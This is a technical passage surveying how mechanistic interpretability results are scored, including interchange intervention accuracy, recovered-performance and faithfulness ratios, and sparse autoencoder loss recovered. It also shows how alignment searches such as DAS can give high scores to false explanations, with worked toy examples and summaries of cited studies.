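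Only some of these groups are evidence that the site carries the variable. If "o1 and o2" is false, the answer depends on o3, so many swaps must change the answer to succeed. If "o1 and o2" is true, the answer is always true, so a swap succeeds if it leaves the answer unchanged. The main group for the earlier site has the same weakness, because "o1 and o2" is false whenever o1 is false. These groups still pointed to the missing variables, but the evidence that the variables are at those sites comes from separate searches, in which Li and colleagues located o3 at the first site and o1 at the earlier one.

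### Lists of people and things

A more realistic case is how language models track which person goes with which object. Suppose a prompt lists ten people, each filling a different container with a different liquid, and ends with the question "Who filled the cup?" The positional hypothesis is that the network finds the cup's position in the list, say fourth, and then retrieves the fourth person.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this hypothesis on nine models with lists of up to 20 entries. Near the beginning and end of the list, swaps almost always had the predicted effect. In the middle, the hypothesis accounted for only about 20 percent of the outputs, and many of the others came from entries near the predicted position.

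They found that networks use two other signals besides position. In one of their examples, the base prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Ann is second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the swap copies only the position, the network answers "jam", the second item in the base. If it copies the name in the question (the lexical signal), the answer is "ale", which Ann loves in the base. If it copies a pointer to the source's answer (the reflexive signal), the answer is "pie".

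Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined model adds the three signals instead of assigning each input to one of them. The lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single entry, while the positional signal is a bell curve that widens towards the middle of the list. The model has 44 fitted parameters for a list of 20 entries. They fitted these on 70 percent of 8,000 combinations of the three signals and ran the final test on another 15 percent. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the combined model's predictions and the output of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three types of question.

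| Model | Similarity to the network's output |
|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 |
| All three signals, with position favouring a single entry | 0.85 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Position only, favouring a single entry | 0.44 |
| Every entry equally likely | 0.50 |

The usual positional hypothesis scores lower than a model that doesn't specify which entry the network picks. Much of the gap comes from treating the position as exact, since using the bell curve alone raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76. The combined model covers all positions, so it leaves no inputs unexplained. But each output in the comparison is the mean over 150 swaps, so a score of 0.95 doesn't show that the model predicts individual swaps equally well.

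Li and colleagues tested the positional hypothesis on the same small Gemma model with lists of ten entries. Only 24 percent of the pairs in their graph had an edge. Their search had no information about positions, yet it returned a group made up mainly of questions about the first three entries and the last one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same pattern by plotting the results for each position.

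The hypothesis also works for many swaps that are not between two inputs in the group. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whether a swap succeeds depends mainly on the position in the source and hardly at all on the position in the base. A swap from a question about the first entry into one about the sixth should therefore often succeed. The reverse swap usually fails, so no edge connects the two inputs. If the hypothesis holds for four of the ten positions and all are equally common, 40 percent of swaps have a reliable source, but only 16 percent are between two inputs in the group.

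### Groups in which the variable never changes

Grouping has a loophole. If a variable has the same value for every input in a group, an inert site passes every test.

This probably explains Li and colleagues' third result. Their directions for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of only 14.3 percent, and about 10 percent of the pairs in the graph had an edge. The search still returned two groups with an IIA of about 98 percent, one dominated by English-speaking cities and the other by Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues describe the directions as highly faithful for these two languages but conclude that they don't represent language in general.

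The prompts within a pair differ only in the city. If both cities are English-speaking, the answer should be English before and after the swap. At an inert site, each language would therefore form a perfect group, and the search would return the largest languages first. When Li and colleagues allowed fewer groups, English separated first and Spanish second, as expected from an inert site. The low density is also consistent with an inert site. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a seventh Spanish-speaking (invented shares), these two languages alone would give a density of about 8 percent.

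The 98 percent result shows that the swap seldom damages the answer, as swapping a badly chosen set of directions might. But it is no evidence that the directions encode the language. Testing that would require swaps between languages, with separate counts of how often the answer stays the same, changes to the source's language, or becomes something else.

The positional group doesn't have this problem. With four equally common positions, three quarters of the pairs have different positions, so most swaps should change the answer.

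The Boolean results of Pîslar and colleagues are harder to interpret, because a site with no effect can give the same figures. Suppose the hypothesis is that such a site carries the value of X after any "not" before it has been applied. This value is true on 32 of the 64 inputs, and all swaps among those 32 succeed trivially, so the explained share is 50 percent. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 have a "not" before X. If the researcher assigns these 16 to the hypothesis that the site carries this "not", their swaps also succeed trivially, and the explained share rises to 75 percent. Pîslar and colleagues report 50 percent as their best result for a single model and 75 percent for this combination.

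These two figures don't show whether GPT-2's sites are inert. The 88 percent for the other combination is better evidence that they aren't, because an inert site could reach at most 75 percent there as well. The results at a minimum IIA of 0.8 show little, since an inert site would score about 0.75 on all inputs. Swapping one of these variables should change the answer only when the source has a different value and the rest of the expression allows that difference to affect the answer, which happens a quarter of the time. In the addition task, an inert site could explain only 10 percent of the 1,000 inputs, because the most common value of X + Y, 11, occurs in 100 of them.

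Geiger, Richardson and Potts noticed the problem in 2020 and required each group to contain both values of the variable. Without this rule, an inert site would have had a perfect group of 1,339 examples, half their data, because the same word was the more general one in each. Their search enforces the rule by first removing the inputs with the fewest successful swaps that changed the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* counts a group only if at least one successful swap in it changed the output. Li and colleagues' search has no such rule and accepts any group of two or more inputs that is dense enough. Reporting the share of swaps in each group that should change the output would show which groups are informative.

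### Choosing the group after seeing the results

The search selects inputs whose swaps succeeded, so a high IIA within the group is not evidence for the explanation, even if the variable varies. We need to know whether the group is larger than expected by chance and whether the explanation holds for new inputs.

Chance can produce large groups if most swaps succeed. Geiger, Richardson and Potts calculated that if each pair of their 2,678 examples had an edge with probability 0.5, a complete group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely. With probability 0.9, the same calculation allows a complete group of about 80, not far below the 98 they found. So a group's size should be judged against the density of the whole graph. For the positional hypothesis, Li and colleagues had 512 prompts and a density of 24 percent. Chance would almost never produce a complete group of more than eight in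 a graph of that size and density, whereas a group containing most questions about four of the ten positions would have about 200 members.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 percent of the data to predict which group an input belongs to, then applied it to the remaining 20 percent. The classifier does not use the results of swaps on these held-out inputs, so a high IIA is not guaranteed. They compared two classifiers for the positional hypothesis.

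| What the classifier sees | IIA among the inputs it selects | Density |
|---|---|---|
| The position that the question asks about | 90% | 81% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 98% | 97% |

The second classifier nearly reproduces the 98 percent density that the search required on the original inputs, so the group is not just due to chance. The first is less accurate, but it gives a rule that people can read and check, which is that the hypothesis holds for questions about the first three entries and the last. The gap in accuracy suggests that position alone doesn't determine where the hypothesis works.

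A group of inputs can pass a held-out test just because the variable is constant within the group. In the language task, the classifier put 90 percent of the cities in the right group. But swaps between new English-speaking cities also succeed trivially, because the language stays the same, so the group would pass the test even if the site had no effect on the output.

Pîslar and colleagues have no new inputs to test, since their graphs contain all 1,000 additions and all 64 expressions. Their search returns a list of inputs for each model and doesn't look for a rule. The rule based on the size of X was only an illustration. Without a rule, nobody can say which model should apply to a sum outside the range they studied, such as 14 + 3 + 12.

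A rule that works on held-out inputs may still fail on inputs of a different kind. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional hypothesis becomes less reliable for middle entries as lists get longer. When they added about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the entries, the positional signal nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except at the first entry. The rule that the hypothesis holds for the first three entries and the last would therefore fail for the second and third entries of such a prompt.

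## Percentages of performance recovered

The explained share counts inputs. When researchers write that an explanation accounts for 90 percent of a behaviour, they usually mean that the network keeps 90 percent of its performance after they disable everything outside the explanation. To disable, or ablate, a part of the network, they overwrite its activations with values that should carry no information about the task. The recovered share is

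(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, N is the intact network, C is the network with only the explained part intact, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The share is 0 if the explained part does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 if it does as well as the intact one. The formula also works for a loss, where lower is better, because the top and the bottom both change sign. Papers on circuits usually call this ratio faithfulness.

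### The ablated baseline

The three-fact network outputs (o1 and o2) or o3. Suppose an explanation includes only site S, which carries o3, and the researcher measures accuracy. The intact network is always right. The researcher has to choose values to write into the ablated parts, and the table shows three options.

| Value written into the ablated parts | Accuracy with S intact | Accuracy with everything ablated | Recovered share |
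|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.80 |
| The value from a random input | 0.813 | 0.531 | 0.60 |
| Always true | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |

In the first row, the network outputs o3, which is wrong on only one of the eight inputs. In the last row, the part that should compute "o1 and o2" always returns true, so the network outputs true whatever S carries.

The share recovered depends on the baseline even if the circuit's performance stays the same. Combining the circuit performance of 0.875 from the first row with the baseline of 0.531 from the second gives a share of 0.73. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates different components in its circuit and baseline runs. Its circuits consist of neurons from layer 16 onwards. The circuit run ablates only the other neurons in those layers, but the baseline run ablates every attention head and every neuron. The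 reported share therefore includes the contribution of the heads and earlier layers, which the circuit run leaves intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that performance is 1 in the intact network, 0 with everything ablated, 0.6 with only the late neurons ablated, and 0.9 with the circuit. The reported share would be 90 percent, although the circuit restores only 0.3 of the 0.4 that the late neurons contribute, or 75 percent.

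### The indirect-object circuit

A well-known early figure comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied the sentence that Asiaee later used, in which "John" occurs twice and GPT-2 small has to supply "Mary". In the circuit they describe, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer the last heads away from it, and the last heads copy the remaining name. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, averaged over prompts. The intact network scored 3.56. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that contain three different names, the score fell by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87 percent of the network's performance.

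The calculation doesn't subtract a baseline, so it assumes that the fully ablated network scores 0. This seems reasonable here, because averages over prompts with other names shouldn't favour Mary or John. If the ablated network had scored 1, the share of performance recovered would have been 82 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, which left out the heads that lower the right name's score and the backup heads, which take over when others fail. It recovered 97 percent of the network's performance, a gap of only 0.1. But it was less complete. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and the network, the network often kept much more of its performance. The larger circuit passed this test for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets whose removal made its score differ from the network's by up to 3.09, almost the whole original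 score.

### Shares above 100 percent

A logit difference has no upper limit, and some heads reduce it. Suppose one group of heads adds 5 to the logit difference, another subtracts 2, and the fully ablated network scores 0, so the intact network scores 3. A circuit with only the first group scores 5 and recovers 167 percent of the performance. A circuit that leaves out the second group and 2 points' worth of the first recovers exactly 100 percent, because the two omissions cancel.

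Real circuits can also have shares above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a share of 3.48 for a circuit in the small language model Pythia-70m. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that 4 of 59 circuits from one discovery method had a share of zero or less on the kind of data used to find them.

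Researchers often accept a circuit if its share reaches a cut-off. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent, and reports values above 100 percent as overshoot. A cut-off with no upper limit would also accept the circuit with a share of 3.48. The choice of cut-off can also change the result of a comparison between networks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the indirect-object circuits of a network after ordinary training and after adversarial training, which exposes it to inputs designed to cause errors. Both versions needed the same number of connections to reach 85 percent, but the adversarially trained one needed far fewer to reach 90 or 95 percent.

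### How the ablation method moves the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a researcher makes when ablating a network, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, which values to substitute, and which token positions to change. Each of the seven earlier studies it compares used a different combination.

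They then tested the indirect-object circuit again. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its score substantially. Ablating with activations from a single other prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. When they ablated connections at specific positions, the median score was well above 100 percent, even though this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.

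The percentage also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the intact network's. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 3 and 5. Both average 4, so dividing the averages gives 100 percent, though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt, because the two errors cancel. Dividing first gives 300 and 71 percent, which average 186 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they divided first. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the intact network had almost no preference between the names there. Measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the circuit's and the network's predictions on each prompt avoids the cancellation, since a divergence is never negative.

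A tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied shows why no single ablation is correct. It was compiled from a known program, and at each position it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies an attention head with token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with zeros destroys the position information, so a circuit found that way has to include the connection. Replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Three automated discovery methods that used values from other inputs had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit, which researchers had defined with zeros. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit with values from other inputs, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

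The ablation method also affects what the indirect-object circuit must include. If it replaces activations with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all. If it replaces them with averages over similar prompts, GPT-2 still predicts a name, and the circuit only has to determine whether that name is Mary or John.

### Circuits of every size

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses the same ablation for every circuit and scores circuits of many sizes. It replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a paired input that has a different answer, then plots the share of the logit difference recovered against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits recover 100 percent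 at every size gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If they all recover 150 percent, CPR improves to 1.5 but CMD worsens to 0.5.

The organisers of the 2025 competition kept both measures, and recommend CPR for finding parts that help the network do the task and CMD for explaining the network's whole algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for one gradient-based method on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B. A single curve can't produce both scores, because if the area under a curve is 3.20, the area between the curve and the line at 1 is at least 2.20. The scores must therefore describe different circuits, probably because ranking connections by how much they help gives a better CPR, while ranking them by the size of their effect in either direction gives a better CMD.

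*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components, because including them lowers the share of performance recovered. The objection is fair for small circuits, but a circuit that also contains enough helpful components can still reach 100 percent. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) uses a variant of CPR that takes absolute values, so harmful effects count as well.

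Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object in *Slaying the Hydra* that both areas give the step from 1 to 2 percent of components the same weight as the step from 50 to 51 percent, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. A circuit that recovers all of the performance from 1 percent of components onwards gets a CPR of 0.99, while one that recovers none of it below 10 percent but 120 percent from there on gets a higher CPR, 1.08. Their circuit recognition score gives more weight to small circuits.

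They also add two measures. "Kill" is the performance lost when the circuit is ablated and the rest is left intact, divided by the loss from ablating everything. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that ablating the circuit does to other tasks, so a circuit that the network needs for everything scores low. They report that their method beat a rival on kill, net and CMD on MIB's public test data, but they don't list CPR among these wins.

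### Loss recovered in causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses the percentage of loss recovered to test hypotheses about what the parts of a network represent. The researcher states which features of the input each part depends on. The test then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same features, and replaces anything irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on an arbitrary input. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements shouldn't hurt the network's performance. The resulting loss is placed on a scale where 100% is the loss of the intact network and 0% is the loss when the network's outputs are shuffled among the inputs.

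Redwood measured the loss recovered on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. One hypothesis recovered 72 percent, even though the remaining loss of 1.22 was higher than the 0.573 a model would get by always giving a probability of 26 percent, the share of sequences that were balanced. The percentage looks high because the network is very confident, so shuffling its outputs makes many of them confidently wrong and gives a high baseline loss. If the intact network's loss was close to 0, the baseline loss must have been about 4.4. Redwood still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps this confidence and each of its mistakes adds a large loss.

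Causal scrubbing is a harder test than replacing activations with their averages. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose activation supposedly exceeds some threshold exactly when a token is a variable containing a string. If the neuron conveys nothing else, replacing its activation with any other typical value above the threshold shouldn't matter. The paper uses averages for its main results and reports that, in early experiments, even one of the conditions in causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy.

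### Loss recovered by sparse autoencoders

To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. They usually score the result as the percentage of loss recovered relative to replacing the activations with zeros. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported that an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss. They also reported that the loss with the reconstruction was equal to that expected of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

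These figures are compatible because their scales differ so much. Writing zeros into the main channel between layers removes everything that earlier layers computed, which raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the increase. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model and 12 with zeros. Recovering 98.2 percent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. Language models improve slowly with compute, and if ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.18, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of 2.18.

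If the loss with zeros were 22, the same reconstruction would recover 99.1 percent, but its compute equivalent would still be 10 percent. The compute equivalent depends on how steeply loss falls with compute. If ten times the compute lowered the loss by only 0.09, an increase of 0.18 would correspond to 1 percent of the compute. Calculating the compute equivalent requires the losses of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute. Gao and colleagues worked with a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture, but most researchers who train autoencoders on someone else's model have no such series.

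That may be why the zero baseline remains common. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it on 1,000 text sequences, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it in a protocol taken from SAEBench. The resulting scores cluster near the top. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on the language model Qwen3-8B with different amounts of data. One recovered 96.6 percent of the loss and another 92.3 percent. But they differed more on a test of whether removing selected features rids a classifier of a misleading association. On that test, 1 is complete success and a negative score means the removal made things worse. The first autoencoder scored −0.386 and the second 0.209.

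### What the retained parts mean

A recovered share measures how much of the network's behaviour survives, while IIA tests what the internal variables mean. In the three-fact network, the two can be related exactly. Keeping S from one input and taking everything else from a second input is the same run as copying S from the first input into the second. The recovered share of 0.60 with values from random inputs therefore equals the rescaled IIA of the hypothesis that S carries the whole answer. Correcting the hypothesis raises the IIA to 1 but leaves the recovered share at 0.60, because the formula for the recovered share does not depend on what S is supposed to carry.

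In the same way, the indirect-object circuit would still recover 87 percent if Wang and colleagues had mixed up the roles of its heads. Their evidence for the roles came from other experiments, such as one showing that the heads said to copy names do so more than 95 percent of the time. Causal scrubbing partly tests the role assigned to a part of the network. It tests which differences between inputs the part ignores, but not whether changing the part's value changes the output as predicted.

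Measuring accuracy can also reward a circuit for differing from the network, because the circuit's accuracy rises when it gets a question right that the network gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores circuits by how often they choose the same answer as the network, right or wrong.

Shares from separate explanations need not add up to 100 percent. With "false" written into the ablated parts, S recovers 80 percent of the three-fact network's accuracy, and the part that computes "o1 and o2" recovers 40 percent by itself. These shares total 120 percent because both parts give the right answer when all three facts are true. If a network needed two facts to both be true, writing "false" into either site would make the output false, so neither site alone would recover any accuracy.

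Redundancy in trained networks has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues removed all the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. In the same network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing each group's activations had an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they held randomly chosen later components fixed to stop them from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

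## High scores for wrong explanations

With enough fresh inputs, researchers can estimate a score to two decimal places, but it may still be high for the wrong reason. They rarely know in advance which part of a network carries a variable, so they search for the alignment that scores best, and the score then reflects the search as well as the hypothesis.

### Searching for the best alignment

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns the first few to the variable. It then runs interchange interventions on training pairs and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs as close as possible to the algorithm's predictions.

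If V is the set of alignment maps that the search may choose from, the reported score for a hypothesis H approximates

max over φ in V of IIA(H, φ)

Adding maps to V can raise this maximum but never lower it, so scores found with different sets of maps aren't comparable. Testing on more data removes the luck of choosing the best of many sites, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a larger V.

If a single direction v of length 1 carries the variable, the swap changes the base's activations to

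h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. The swap reads how far apart the two inputs lie along v, then moves the base by that distance along v.

### A swap through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so x reaches the output only through the third. The first also holds x, but they call it disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

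Suppose instead that v combines the first two hidden numbers in equal parts, and we swap its value from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1. The first hidden number differs by 4 between these inputs, so the swap adds half of that, 2, to each of the first two numbers. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer. The swap gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that v carries x has an IIA of 1, even though the network never uses the second number unless someone intervenes.

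Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, where "John" is the repeated name and "Mary" the right answer. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this information. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names. Each test swap used two sentences that differ only in this order, so a successful swap makes GPT-2 answer "John".

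| What they swapped | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the feed-forward part of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the component of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the main channel after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the component of it that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

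A reduction of 100 percent would leave GPT-2 undecided between the names on average. The feed-forward part has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers into the main channel, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect. When Makelov and colleagues removed the learned direction's component in those dimensions, most of the direction's effect disappeared. The direction in the main channel lost little of its effect in the comparable test, and they consider it a faithful account of how GPT-2 represents the order of the names.

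In another experiment, they learned a direction in a copy of the layer with random weights and added the effect of the swap to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than swapping along the direction in the real layer did. So the layer's position between the heads that write the order and the heads that read it was enough to produce the effect, whatever the layer had learned to compute.

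### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, from the group that developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that GPT-2 small completes about 92 percent of these sentences correctly, and they regard an IIA of 4 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also distrust the logit difference as a measure because it can fall by about half without changing the answer, as when a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if swapping it consistently removes half of the logit difference, even if that swap changes few answers by itself.

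Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". A network's activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so they see nothing suspicious in a swap that uses this variation. They show that in the small copying network, the third hidden number, which Makelov and colleagues call faithful, also fails the test of removing the unreadable component. Swapping that number from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but swapping only its readable component gives 1.8.

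The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so the test favours the wrong direction. Rescaling the readable component to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, gives 5 for both directions, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse. This network's output reads only one direction, so every candidate has the same readable component apart from its length. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works on GPT-2, where the main channel receives 768 numbers from the layer.

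Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in the small network depend on the choice of coordinates. After a rotation, the "illusory" direction carries x to the output, and the third number splits into a disconnected and a dormant part. They reply that the division of a real network into heads and feed-forward parts isn't arbitrary in this way. They also argue that a suitable direction should exist in nearly every feed-forward part between two communicating heads, and they find it implausible that all of these parts take part in the computation.

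The disagreement is about whether an explanation must describe an ordinary run or only what happens under the tested swaps. IIA measures what happens under the swaps. In the name task, however, the IIA score was too low to mislead anyone who relied on it. Makelov and colleagues also used swaps to change GPT-2 XL's answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, and these swaps often succeeded. But Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, and the hypothesis was only that the direction carries the source's answer.

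### Parasite features

More recent experiments produced strong effects on new inputs for explanations that are almost certainly false. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a spurious link between two directions that are unconnected in the network's normal operation. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes, and the steering direction changes the output when the activations are pushed along it. A search can read the class from the discriminative direction and write to the steering direction, and the paper calls the result a parasite feature.

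Suppose a language model matches verbs to their subjects correctly. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The false hypothesis is that the model chooses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". To use invented numbers, let the new neuron be −1 for men and 1 for women. The model uses a singular verb when the value along the steering direction is below −1 and a plural verb when it is above 1. Every singular subject has a value of −3 along that direction.

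A rotation must read and write along the same direction. It can therefore move the activations along the steering direction by at most half of the difference in the new neuron, which is 1. The activations end up at −2, and the verb stays singular. An invertible linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b) w, where r·w = 1

This lets it amplify the difference. The table shows the result when it reads the new neuron and writes three times the difference to the steering direction.

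| Subject in the base | Subject in the source | Position after the swap | Network's verb | Verb under the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | 3 | are | are |
| woman | man | −9 | is | is |
| man | man | −3 | is | is |
| woman | woman | −3 | is | are |

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem about when such a map exists. For perpendicular directions, the amplification c has to satisfy

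(M + t) / 2d < c < g / s

Here the two classes lie beyond −d and d on the discriminative direction, and s is the largest spread within a class. The steering thresholds are −t and t, M is the largest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction, and g is the smallest distance from any activation to a threshold. The lower limit ensures that swaps between classes always cross the threshold, and the upper limit ensures that swaps within a class never do. In the example, c must be above (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and there is no upper limit because the classes have no spread.

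According to the theorem, the algorithm is then an exact abstraction, but the last row of the table is a counterexample. Swapping an input into itself changes nothing under any alignment map, so the network still continues "the woman" with "is". The theorem holds only if the network and the algorithm also agree on ordinary inputs. (The proof also assumes that small movements between the thresholds leave the output unchanged.) In their experiment, Sutter and colleagues avoid the problem by training the map to leave the verb unchanged when both subjects have the same gender, although the hypothesis predicts otherwise.

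They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify. (The proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way, but adding them repairs it.)

### What the search found in language models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues rotated the activations, applied a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of the two. They trained all maps on activations in the main channel, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching.

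The gender of the subject did control the number of the verb in several models. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap raises the odds of the intended verb form over the other. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83, about a 17-fold increase in the odds, compared with 2.03 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation alone did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46. Real agreement between the number of the subject and the verb scored higher, at 4.3 in Pythia-1b.

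In another test, Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had to name the sentiment. The search linked the subject's topic (entertainment or food) to the answer. The 400 test pairs used new nouns and adjectives. In the half where the two topics differed, both sentences in each pair expressed the same sentiment, yet the swap made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

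The most important case is the carry in two-digit addition, because researchers had seriously proposed this variable. Mueller and colleagues had found only faint signs of it in Llama with existing methods. With the extra linear step, Sutter and colleagues found a strong alignment at layer 20. Swapping in the carry value from a problem with no carry should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and the swaps usually had this effect.

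They then trained the same kind of map on a false hypothesis, in which changing the carry changes the answer by n instead of 10. For every n from 1 to 9, the swaps succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time. Llama surely doesn't add 3 when it carries, so a high score for 10 is weak evidence that it adds 10.

Two further checks support the same conclusion. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space found with the map and recorded how the output changed. For the carry and gender hypotheses, the two classes of input separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, each class already lay in the region that produces its own verb form. When the researchers removed the two dimensions found for the carry, Llama's accuracy on addition was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the intact model and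 an average of 99.12 percent after removing random pairs of dimensions.

They acknowledge that networks can compensate for a missing part, so the small loss doesn't prove that Llama ignores these dimensions. The results also don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it might represent one non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues offer no general remedy beyond checking carefully whether an apparent pathway is parasitic.

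### Unrestricted alignment maps

An arbitrary alignment map can create false links even more easily than a few extra linear parameters can. In the earlier paper *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. The result needs some assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in a layer, and that the layer's activations can produce every possible output.

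Roughly, if different inputs produce distinct activations, a map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input, attach whatever value the algorithm gives to the variable, and, after a swap, send the combination to activations that produce the predicted output. "Any algorithm" still has to match the network's outputs on ordinary inputs, because swapping an input into itself changes nothing. The network doesn't need to compute the variable, as long as it preserves enough information about the input for the map to compute it.

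Experiments support this. On the shapes task, non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent in networks with random weights. In randomly initialised Pythia language models, they reached 100 percent on the "Mary and John" task. The maps also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. A swap from an input into itself would fail wherever the model's own answer is wrong, so these tests can have included few such swaps.

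More powerful maps also removed a difference between layers that the original DAS experiments had found on the shapes task. In those experiments, the first layer was easier to align than later ones, which could suggest where a network computes something.

### Which controls work

Restricting the alignment map to rotations rules out lookup tables but not every false link, as the results for GPT-2 medium show. Searching only in the main channel doesn't help either, since the parasite features were found there. A rotation will also miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly.

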